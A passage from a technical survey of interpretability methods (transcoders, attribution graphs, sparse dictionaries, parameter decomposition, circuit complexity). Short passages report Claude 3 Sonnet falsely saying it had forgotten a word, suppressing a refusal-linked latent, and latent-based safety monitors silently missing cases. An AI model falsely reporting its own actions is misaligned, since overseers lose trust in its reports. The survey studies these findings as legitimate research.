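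4. Hold the recorded attention patterns and factors fixed, so that one latent's effect on another becomes a simple product.
5. Draw a node for every token, active latent, error and candidate output, connect them, and remove the nodes and connections with little influence.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of a connection from a source s to a target t as

A = aₛ × w

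where aₛ is the source's activation and w measures how strongly the source's output direction feeds the target's encoder. If aₛ is 2 and w is 0.4, the source contributes 0.8 to the target. If an error node contributes another 0.5 and the target's bias is −0.3, the target's activation is 1.

The error nodes guarantee that the rebuilt model gives the same output as the original on the given input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this guarantee doesn't extend to other inputs, because the errors are different on each one. Exact agreement therefore doesn't show that the transcoders are accurate.

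Two scores measure how much a graph relies on its error nodes. Completeness is the share of the influence arriving at nodes that comes from latents and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score follows whole paths from the input to the output and counts the share, weighted by strength, that avoids error nodes entirely. Shi and colleagues report the scores that Ameisen et al. (2025) obtained on an 18-layer model with 10 million latents:

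| | Separate transcoder per layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The large gain in the replacement score comes mostly from shorter paths. A path's chance of avoiding errors at every step is roughly the completeness raised to the power of the path's length. That gives 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for separate transcoders and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder, close to the reported replacement scores.

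*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 for its new cross-layer design and 0.577 for separate transcoders with the same number of active latents. Their completeness scores were 0.902 and 0.894, respectively. Even with the new design, more than a third of the weighted influence passes through errors. Scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

In case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take a lot of human work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, a model that handles images, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group related nodes automatically. Training the dictionaries also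 takes a lot of computing power. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, took over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The narrower latents may reflect real distinctions in the model, but splitting a latent can also lower the loss when no such distinctions exist. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial test by Makelov et al. in which the data had only two features. For a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly built dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. The number of latents therefore doesn't show how many features there are.

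Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one feature is "this word starts with S" and another is "this word is *short*". The second is never active without the first. If their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, activating a separate latent for each gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ on the word "short". The dictionary can point the second latent along the sum of both directions and leave the first inactive. The reconstruction is identical, but the penalty falls to √2λ, about 1.41λ. The first latent then appears to detect words that start with S but misses "short".

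Chanin et al. found this case in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. The latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", and a latent for that word served its function instead. Removing the second latent lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across the dictionaries they tested, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with both width and sparsity. Shi et al. caution that the rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only a spelling task. Still, a safety monitor that relied on one such latent could miss some cases without any sign of failure.

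### Different random starts

If a dictionary listed a model's real features, training it again from a different random start should give the same list. Leask et al. trained two dictionaries with 3,072 latents each and found that 94% of the latents in the first had a match in the second.

A match in this test only required a cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of up to about 45 degrees. In the earlier embedding example, a direction with a cosine of 0.98 to the right one still reversed a sign. A dictionary that reproduces well by this test could therefore still give the wrong codes.

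According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov et al. (2026) later found that the latents that don't reappear in other runs had little effect on reconstruction or prediction, and tended to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces from one run to the next. Different runs may therefore represent the same information with different axes. The disagreement would then be a smaller problem for detection than for circuit analysis, which treats each latent as a separate part.

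Leask et al. also tested whether latents are basic units by training a small autoencoder on the directions of the latents in a large GPT-2 dictionary. The autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in these directions, using about four of its own latents for each. At least some latents therefore look like combinations of simpler ones, although the test used only the dictionary's weights, not the model's behaviour.

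### What dictionaries leave out

Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but the gains shrink. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels et al. fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708/F^0.317

where F is the number of latents. By this formula, a dictionary with about 16,000 latents leaves 31% unexplained and one with about a million leaves 22%. No dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6%, although that limit is an extrapolation and not a proven bound.

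Engels et al. could predict the squared size of the error from the activations with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95, where 1 would be perfect, so the errors are not just random noise. Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones.

Variance is a poor guide to how much a component affects the model's output, though. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee et al. (2026) that separated out a component accounting for only 6–7% of the variance in the activation patterns for various concepts. Exchanging this component between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers exchanged the remainder. Variance can also overstate a direction's importance. Braun et al. found a dictionary that devoted 593 latents to a direction with almost no effect on the output after the first token. When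 they trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's output as well, it used two latents for that direction.

### Descriptions and detectors on new data

Researchers usually describe a latent from the text on which it is most active, so the description may hold only for that kind of text. Bolukbasi et al. showed this problem in 2021 with BERT, an early language model. Annotators read sets of sentences that produced the highest values on individual coordinates of BERT's activations, and found a common theme in 80% of the sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The themes often changed with the source of the sentences, and each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different themes across four collections of text. Labeling dictionary latents from their top examples carries the same risk, although this study did not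 test such latents.

A second test, by Kantamneni et al., compared classifiers trained on latents with ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations under four difficult conditions, including test data that differed from the training data. The classifiers trained on latents did worse on average under all four, though they did better on some datasets.

Latents can also transfer surprisingly well to kinds of data they were not trained on, though an analyst has to check each one. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text alone, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent still responded to pictures of the bridge.

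### Dictionaries that stay near their random start

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard scores reveal when a dictionary has found the wrong features. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the directions. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, even though all four explained about 71% of the variance.

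They then trained restricted versions of the dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. This second version nearly matched ordinary dictionaries, scoring 0.88 to their 0.90 on how accurately written descriptions predicted a latent's activity. On a test of editing one fact without changing others, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, it scored 0.73 and ordinary dictionaries scored 0.72.

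A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction still has considerable room to learn, because it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong match. The version with fixed directions is a cleaner control, but its results are mixed. It scored 0.57–0.62 on fact editing, against 0.72–0.74 for ordinary dictionaries, and its JumpReLU variant explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%. But when Korznikov and colleagues used the single best latent to detect a concept, both kinds of dictionary scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often fit a concept by chance.

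Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of dictionaries in general, and they did not test transcoders. Other controls do separate learned dictionaries from random ones. Makelov et al. found that a dictionary with fixed random directions gave markedly worse control than a learned one over GPT-2's answers on a task where the model has to work out which person a sentence refers to. Karvonen et al. found that dictionaries captured 48% of the tested board properties for a trained chess-playing model and 11% for an untrained one. A linear probe reached 98%, so the dictionaries had learned real information but missed much of what was there.

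### One prompt or the whole function

In their 2025 paper, Adler and colleagues make a more basic objection. They argue that circuits built from autoencoders and transcoders show which features influence which others on a specific input, but not how features depend on each other across all inputs, what function produces that dependence, or what mechanism computes the function.

A small case makes the objection concrete. Here are two ways to compute x AND y:

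| x | y | ReLU(x + y − 1) | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first is a positive witness for the AND. The second starts from x and subtracts it if y is false, as a negative witness would. Suppose a transcoder has learned the second version, and an analyst draws a graph for the input where both variables are true. The unit that computes ReLU(x − y) is inactive, so it doesn't appear in the graph. The only connection to the output comes from x, so y seems irrelevant, even though setting it to 0 would change the output.

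The objection about inputs is therefore right for a single graph. One possible reply is that the transcoder's weights don't change from prompt to prompt, so an analyst can look up every latent that might affect another, including inactive ones. This would reveal the role of y in the example, but it works less well in a language model, because connections that run through attention depend on the prompt and the fixed weights contain interference. Olah et al. (2025) examined one feature in a small language model and found that the weights of real and accidental connections overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. They label their report low-confidence.

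Every transcoder latent has an explicit formula that determines exactly when it becomes active, but many such formulas together may not be reducible to a simple rule. In one study of addition by Lindsey et al., the transcoder had a separate latent for each sum, like the entries of a lookup table. An analyst can use such a list to predict the answers it covers, but it doesn't explain how the model would handle a new sum.

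The objection about mechanism is the hardest to answer. A transcoder learns to match the outputs of an MLP block, and its latents replace the block's neurons. If the model computed the AND in the first way and the transcoder in the second, their outputs would be the same on every Boolean input. Setting both variables to one half would reveal the difference, because the first version gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. This is the difference between functional substitution and mechanistic faithfulness in the scale of Shi and colleagues. They conclude that a replacement model can achieve functional substitution while its mechanistic faithfulness remains unresolved, since part of its agreement with the original comes from the error nodes.

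Defenders of attribution graphs can answer that a graph is a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test on the original model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), for example, used transcoder circuits to study whether language models plan rhymes in advance. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, they counted a model as planning only if it represented the planned word before producing it and that representation affected whether the word appeared. An explanation can meet both conditions without identifying any neurons. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model plans, but not for someone who wants to predict what the model will do after pruning, which changes the neurons and weights that the transcoder has replaced.

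### Detection, steering and editing

A latent can also be useful without matching a feature exactly. But simpler methods tend to do better than latents at detecting a concept that someone has already named. Wu et al. tested detectors for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, and supervised methods trained on small sets of examples beat dictionary latents.

The case for using dictionaries is stronger when nobody knows in advance what to look for. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, although it can't do this. Among the active latents, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they say they might not have predicted. When they raised this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and replied that it couldn't forget. This result comes from a single prompt, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody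 has yet measured the benefit of finding unexpected concepts.

Results for steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations) are just as uneven. Wu et al. scored steering from 0 to 2 on whether the target concept appeared, the text stayed fluent and the model still followed its instructions. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, while dictionary latents scored 0.165. Part of the problem was choosing the right latent. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose latents using labelled examples, dictionaries came close to a standard fine-tuning method but still did worse than prompting.

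Individual latents can have large effects. In a preliminary report on Claude 3.5 Haiku from November 2025, the model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding a harmful intent to the questions reduced accuracy to 48.1%, and suppressing one latent linked to refusal raised it to 93%. The report did not include a broad check for side effects, which can be severe. When Cassano et al. (2026) used published dictionary methods to erase concepts from image generators, 43–61% of the pictures had visible flaws, compared with 1–2% from the unmodified generators. In one case, using the latents only to locate the affected patches, and then replacing those patches, cut the rate from 57% to 16.3%, so the dictionary had located the right patches but adjusting its latents was a poor way to edit them.

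The most convincing case of editing is SHIFT, a method by Marks et al. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender matched profession perfectly, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. For the small model Pythia-70M, they found 67 latents that influenced the classifier. A person read through these and switched off the 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random latents left it at 24.4%. For Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure raised accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%, and retraining the classifier afterwards brought it to 92.9%, almost as good as training on balanced data from the start. The person doing the editing knew which cue to look for, and the test covered only one dataset. But the random control shows that the latents carried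 the information given in their descriptions, which a high score for readable descriptions cannot establish.

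## Splitting trained weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits a network's trained weights into components and, unlike a transcoder, keeps the network's own neurons. Removing some components leaves a network with the same architecture but different weights. Like sign-reading, parameter decomposition is a way to find mechanisms in the weights, but it uses training instead of inspection.

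### Three requirements

This line of work began with attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method that *Interpretability in Parameter Space* tested on the original 50-neuron network. It has three requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- On any one input, the network needs only a few of the components.
- Each component is simple, meaning that its weight matrices have low rank.

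The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns it combines. A rank-one matrix computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, and each output is a fixed multiple of that sum.

The second and third requirements come from counting how many bits it takes to describe what the network did on one input. Naming one component out of C takes log₂ C bits, and the method charges another α bits for each unit of rank:

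cost of one input = sum, over the components the network needs, of (log₂ C + α × rank)

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a small network of the kind in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which stores five features in two numbers. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. Here are three ways to split the matrix, with their costs when one feature is active:

| Components | Rank of each | Number the network needs | Cost in bits |
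|---|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix | 2 | 1 | 2α |
| Five columns | 1 | 1 | 2.3 + α |
| Ten single weights | 1 | 2 | 6.6 + 2α |

When one feature is active, splitting the matrix into columns gives the shortest description length if α is above 2.3. Below that, leaving the matrix whole gives a shorter one, and at α = 0 the method would return the original network as its only component. So α controls how finely the method divides the weights. The best split also depends on sparsity. With two features active, the five columns have a description length of 4.6 + 2α, which is longer than that of the whole matrix at any α.

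Training can't minimise a count directly, so the actual loss has three approximate terms. The first penalises any difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The second penalises changes in the output when the network runs with only the components selected for a given input, and the third penalises an approximate measure of those components' rank. The method selects components by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much each one affects the output. On the five-feature network, it found one component per column.

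### Rank-one pieces and random masks

Attribution-based decomposition has three practical problems. Every component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components of a network with 67 million weights would take 67 billion numbers. The user has to choose how many components to select. The method also uses gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes and can poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

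*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changes the method to deal with these faults. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. An extra network learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, where 1 means needed and 0 means not needed. These predictions replace the earlier method's gradients and its fixed number of selected components.

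To check the predictions, training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can take any strength. Training penalises changes in the network's output under these masks, along with high importance values.

The random masks rule out some wrong decompositions that look right. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 1, and this weight is split into components of 1, 1, 1 and −2. Each of the first three is marked as important on a different third of the data, and the last is never marked. Running only the marked component always gives the right answer, although the division into thirds is invented. Random masks multiply each unmarked component by a random number r between 0 and 1, so the weight on the first third becomes 1 + r₂ + r₃ − 2r₄. This can be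 anything from −1 to 3, so the output is usually wrong.

In one toy test, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* used a small network with its neurons spread over two layers. The method separated the input weights by input feature. It split the output weights of the two layers into 50 subcomponents in total, all active for every input feature. The paper interprets these as a single component of rank 50. A three-layer version gave 51 subcomponents. This interpretation is plausible, but the networks were variants of the 50-neuron model whose good results turned out to depend on its residual connection, so the correct decomposition is uncertain.

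### Choosing the worst masks

Random masks can also hide errors, because the effects of many subcomponents can largely cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change an output slightly, half of them by 0.1 and half by −0.1. Random masks typically leave a total error of about 0.3. Removing only the 50 with negative effects would produce an error of 5.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary, a second optimiser that searches for the masks that change the output most. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test, because inactive features in a network with superposition always cause some interference, and the adversary could add up this interference as in the example. When they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary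 use the same mask settings for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find faults that recur.

They also added a penalty on how often the network needs each subcomponent, because the other penalties don't always separate features. In the earlier two-feature example, h = f₁ − f₂, the weights form the matrix (1, −1), which already has rank one. Splitting it into (1, 0) and (0, −1) never reduces the number of subcomponents that an input needs, so the other penalties don't favor the split. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in practice, where some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming signal was positive and the other when it was negative. The new penalty is larger for one subcomponent that the network needs half the time than the total for two that it needs a quarter of the time each.

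### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they had trained. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the embedding matrix. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were used, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

The next table gives the model's loss on new text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column expresses the same result as the share of the original training after which the model had reached that loss:

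| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column exaggerates small differences because loss falls very slowly late in training. Even so, a model that keeps only the subcomponents marked as important predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training, so the thousands of others still contribute something.

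The masked model does worse when the adversary chooses the masks. After 20 steps of searching for bad masks, the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3. Guessing every token with equal probability would give at most 10.8, so the masked model was then far worse than a uniform guess, even though the adversary could only weaken or remove parts that the method had marked as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a good decomposition should be, but they think more robustness is achievable.

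VPD looks better when compared with transcoders. Replacing all four MLP blocks with ordinary transcoders raised the loss more than VPD did at the same sparsity. Transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output could beat VPD when tested under the conditions they were trained in. In one such comparison, they raised the loss by 0.23 and VPD raised it by 0.42. But those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they ran on each other's outputs, while VPD raised it by only 0.32 to 0.42 however it was tested. This is fairly good evidence that transcoders trained in this way learn to compensate for particular errors, and that VPD's subcomponents stay closer to what the blocks compute.

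### What the components do

Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. One in the second layer is active on the word "it", and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Some of the clearest results concern attention layers, in which several heads work in parallel. Each head matches a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to determine how much information to take from each. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together direct attention to recent tokens. Both extend over several heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of the mechanism. Removing their interaction eliminated the attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them.

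To trace a prediction through the whole model, they used the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that still produced this prediction, in two ways:

| Search method | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her", all others off | Probability under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All others switched off | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
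| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. But together the six give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out the parts that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects many published circuits for which researchers switched everything else off at once. They do not try to explain all 150 subcomponents.

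As a more practical test, the researchers edited a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon, changing its write direction so that the model would continue with "o" to make a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples was more effective for the same amount of disturbance elsewhere. Fine-tuning on ten examples disturbed the model's behavior on the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed it more on the rest of the dataset. The researchers describe the example as cherry-picked, since few tasks have subcomponents devoted to them so exclusively.

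### Larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried VPD on single matrices from larger models and got poor results. VPD learns only from changes in the model's final output, and removing a small part of one matrix out of many may barely affect that output. The paper proposes activation-supported parameter decomposition, which trains a sparse autoencoder alongside the components. Each autoencoder latent switches one rank-one component on or off, and the active components have to reproduce the matrix's own output.

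They measured how coherent the components were by showing a language model four texts that activate a component and one that activates a different component. The score is how often it identified the odd one out, and guessing gives 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Activation-supported | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

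Poor tuning could explain part of VPD's failure. Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for all three models, and Bushnaq and colleagues list this penalty among the settings that need the most adjustment. But a version with automatic adjustment and the extra reconstruction target still scored only 0.25 on Gemma and 0.24 on Qwen, so at the least, VPD is hard to transfer to a new model.

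Cao and colleagues' activation-supported method doesn't require the components to add up to the original weights, and it omits the tests with random and adversarial masks. They dropped both after mixed or negative results. They show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, and on Qwen the transcoder scored about as well as their method. Their components were better for editing, though. Removing those with the strongest influence on a chosen feature of Qwen's activations was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 for VPD.

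They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and used these to study a well-known circuit. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. The components matched the circuit's known steps, including detecting the repeated name. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that keeps the model from choosing the repeated name. Some components were less specific than the circuit seems to require. One responded to any token that follows a name, although the computation depends on the token after "John".

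### Components compared with codes

Parameter decomposition doesn't require knowing the features in advance. It needs a sample of text, and someone can label the components afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write the labels, and some missed part of what a subcomponent did. Sign-reading needs no data, but its inputs must already be labelled.

Both approaches can treat a computation spread over many neurons as one object. In the hand-made network with four neurons and six ANDs, the first-layer matrix splits naturally into six rank-one components. The component for a ∧ a′ adds the two variables and sends the sum to neurons 1 and 2, so its read direction gives the variables of the AND and its write direction gives the code. As long as at most two variables are true, removing this component changes the final answers only when a and a′ are both true. A correct decomposition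 would therefore recover the same design as reading the codes.

The match is less exact for trained networks with negative witnesses. In the eight-AND network, x₃ and x₁₁ have matching weights on their code but opposite signs on neuron 3. The columns of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of one another, so no single subcomponent can contain both patterns. The clause needs at least two subcomponents, one that adds the variables and one that subtracts them. The first matters mainly when both variables are true, and the second when only one is. VPD's optional clustering step groups subcomponents that the network needs at the same time, so it might well put these two in separate groups.

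The greatest difference is whether the result gives the function that the neurons compute. From a code and the biases, an analyst can tell that a clause is an AND of certain variables. A component shows what a matrix reads and writes, but not what the neurons then compute from it. If the biases in the four-neuron network were 0 instead of −1, the component for a and a′ would be the same, but its neurons would compute ReLU(a + a′), a soft OR. An analyst could tell the two cases apart by checking when the network needs the component, which is easy with two Boolean variables and much harder with hundreds of continuous ones. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs record how strongly components influence each other, not the function that connects them. They have begun to study how subcomponents interact at the MLP neurons, where that function would have to be found.

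### Settings, cost and the missing answer key

VPD has many settings. If the penalty on importance is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly. If it is too low, too many subcomponents are active. Two learning rates also usually need extensive tuning. The number of available subcomponents matters much less. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied it from half to four times the usual number, between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use each time, while the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is strong evidence against the worry that VPD just uses however many subcomponents are available.

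Decomposing such a small model took a lot of compute. It used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what the model had trained on, with several runs of the model at each step. Based on the published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing only the parts that matter for a chosen kind of text might take less compute. Cao and colleagues used about 2 billion tokens and four GPUs for GPT-2 small, but without the adversarial tests that account for much of the compute VPD uses.

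It is harder to answer the objection that nobody knows the correct components of a language model. One indirect check is to repeat the decomposition from different random starts. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each direction with its closest counterpart in another run and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Method | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
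| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders with standard training | 0.81 |

Before training, the figure for whole subcomponents was 0.01, so the runs do find something in common, but most subcomponents have no close match. The lack of close matches also weakens one of the arguments that VPD doesn't split features, which is that only 2.7% of the subcomponents in a small decomposition had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 57% for transcoders. A method that finds mostly different subcomponents in each run will produce few matches of any kind.

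Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than agreement between runs. If so, a subcomponent is part of one valid way to divide the weights, and an analyst needs further evidence to call it the model's own mechanism.

Networks with known codes could provide a better test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to check parameter decomposition against the known codes in their 50-neuron network. A working method should split the input weights into 100 components, each reading one input and writing mainly to the five to seven neurons in that input's code.

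## Uniqueness, search cost and the step to large networks

Contradictory explanations of the same network can all pass the usual tests, even when the network is very small. Méloux et al. (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on Boolean functions, enumerated the possible explanations instead of stopping at the first good one, and found that many incompatible explanations passed. An explanation has to name both an algorithm and the part of the network that runs it, so two explanations can disagree about either.

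Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that one can enumerate by hand. It has two inputs and six components. The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise:

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | always 0 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel, as do 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is a subset of the components, and it is faithful if it alone gives the same output as the full network. Of the 64 subsets, 16 are faithful on all four inputs. One is component 1 alone, which suggests that the network copies x₂. Another, disjoint from the first, consists of components 2 and 4, which suggests that the network compares the two inputs and then combines the result with x₁.

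Researchers usually prefer smaller circuits, and Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality. Applied to their example, the definitions give these counts:

| Requirement for a faithful circuit | Circuits that meet it |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Quasi-minimal: at least one component is indispensable | 16 |
| Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks it | 5 |
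| Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit is smaller | 1 |

The last requirement selects component 1, but an explanation that mentions only component 1 wrongly predicts that deleting component 2 from the full network changes nothing. The deletion changes the output from x₂ to x₁ XOR x₂. If an explanation has to predict the effect of every possible deletion, only two of the 16 circuits qualify. One contains components 1 to 5, and the other also includes component 6, which does nothing.

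One response to the problem is to use stricter tests of this kind, and the other is to accept several explanations, as long as each predicts what its user needs to know. For example, Component 1 is enough for predicting the intact network's output, but not for pruning. Bushnaq and colleagues take the second approach to their weight components, which differ between runs.

Sign codes look less ambiguous, at least in a single layer with labelled inputs. A formula without negated variables has a single shortest form as an OR of ANDs, and a fixed rule about signs assigns each clause one set of neurons. Two analysts who follow the rule will therefore agree, but they would also agree about an untrained network, where the sets are accidental. Agreement alone doesn't show that the network uses the codes. In deeper layers, W = CD is ambiguous again.

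### Tests that cover every nearby input

Most tests compare a circuit with the network on a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region. They feed the same input to the circuit and a full copy of the network, and the verifier has to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ for every input within a distance ε of a chosen point.

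The two ways of computing AND from the discussion of transcoders, ReLU(x + y − 1) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − y), agree on all four Boolean inputs. But at x = y = 0.9, the first gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.9. A verifier that lets each input move by 0.1 and tolerates an output difference of 0.05 would reject either as a substitute for the other.

A second guarantee concerns the neurons outside the circuit. To test a circuit, researchers must set those neurons to some value, often zero or an average, and the result can depend on that choice. Hadad and colleagues use the verifier to prove that the circuit works for every combination of values the outside neurons can take across a range of inputs.

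They tested their method on standard image models. Their circuits came with proofs of robustness, whereas circuits found by sampling stopped being faithful after even tiny changes to the input. The proofs cover only the chosen regions and don't guarantee that a circuit is unique. All 16 circuits in the XOR example match the network on every Boolean input, so comparing their outputs on those inputs can't distinguish them.

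### How many circuits there are to check

Enumerating every circuit quickly becomes impossible. The first two rows below count subsets of neurons in one layer. The others give the approximate number of tests that three search procedures need, ignoring constant factors:

| | 16 neurons | 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All subsets | 65,536 | 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ |
| Subsets of exactly five neurons | 4,368 | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
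| Binary search | 4 | 14 |
| One pass, trying to remove each neuron once | 16 | 10,000 |
| Repeated passes until nothing more can go | 256 | 100 million |

At a billion subsets per second, checking every group of five neurons in the larger layer would take about 26 years.

Binary search is fast because it only has to find one neuron that the remaining circuit needs. The neurons can be listed in any order. The circuit works with none of them removed and fails with all of them removed, so at some point in the list, removing one more neuron breaks it. The search tests the circuit with the first half of the list removed. If the circuit still works, there is a breaking point in the second half, and if it fails, there is one in the first half. Repeating this about 14 times finds a neuron whose removal breaks the circuit that remains at that point. That circuit is quasi-minimal, but it may still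 contain thousands of unnecessary neurons.

Repeated passes produce a locally minimal circuit, but each test may require a slow proof. At one second per test, 100 million tests would take about three years.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether better algorithms could avoid such long searches. It classifies the questions researchers ask about networks made of ordinary neuron layers as easy or hard. A question is easy if some algorithm can answer it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. No such algorithm exists for the hard questions if P ≠ NP, a widely held conjecture, is true.

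| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Easy |
| Which circuit reproduces the output on one input and has at least one indispensable neuron? | Easy |
| Does a circuit of at most u neurons reproduce the output on one input? | Hard |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output on one input? | Hard |
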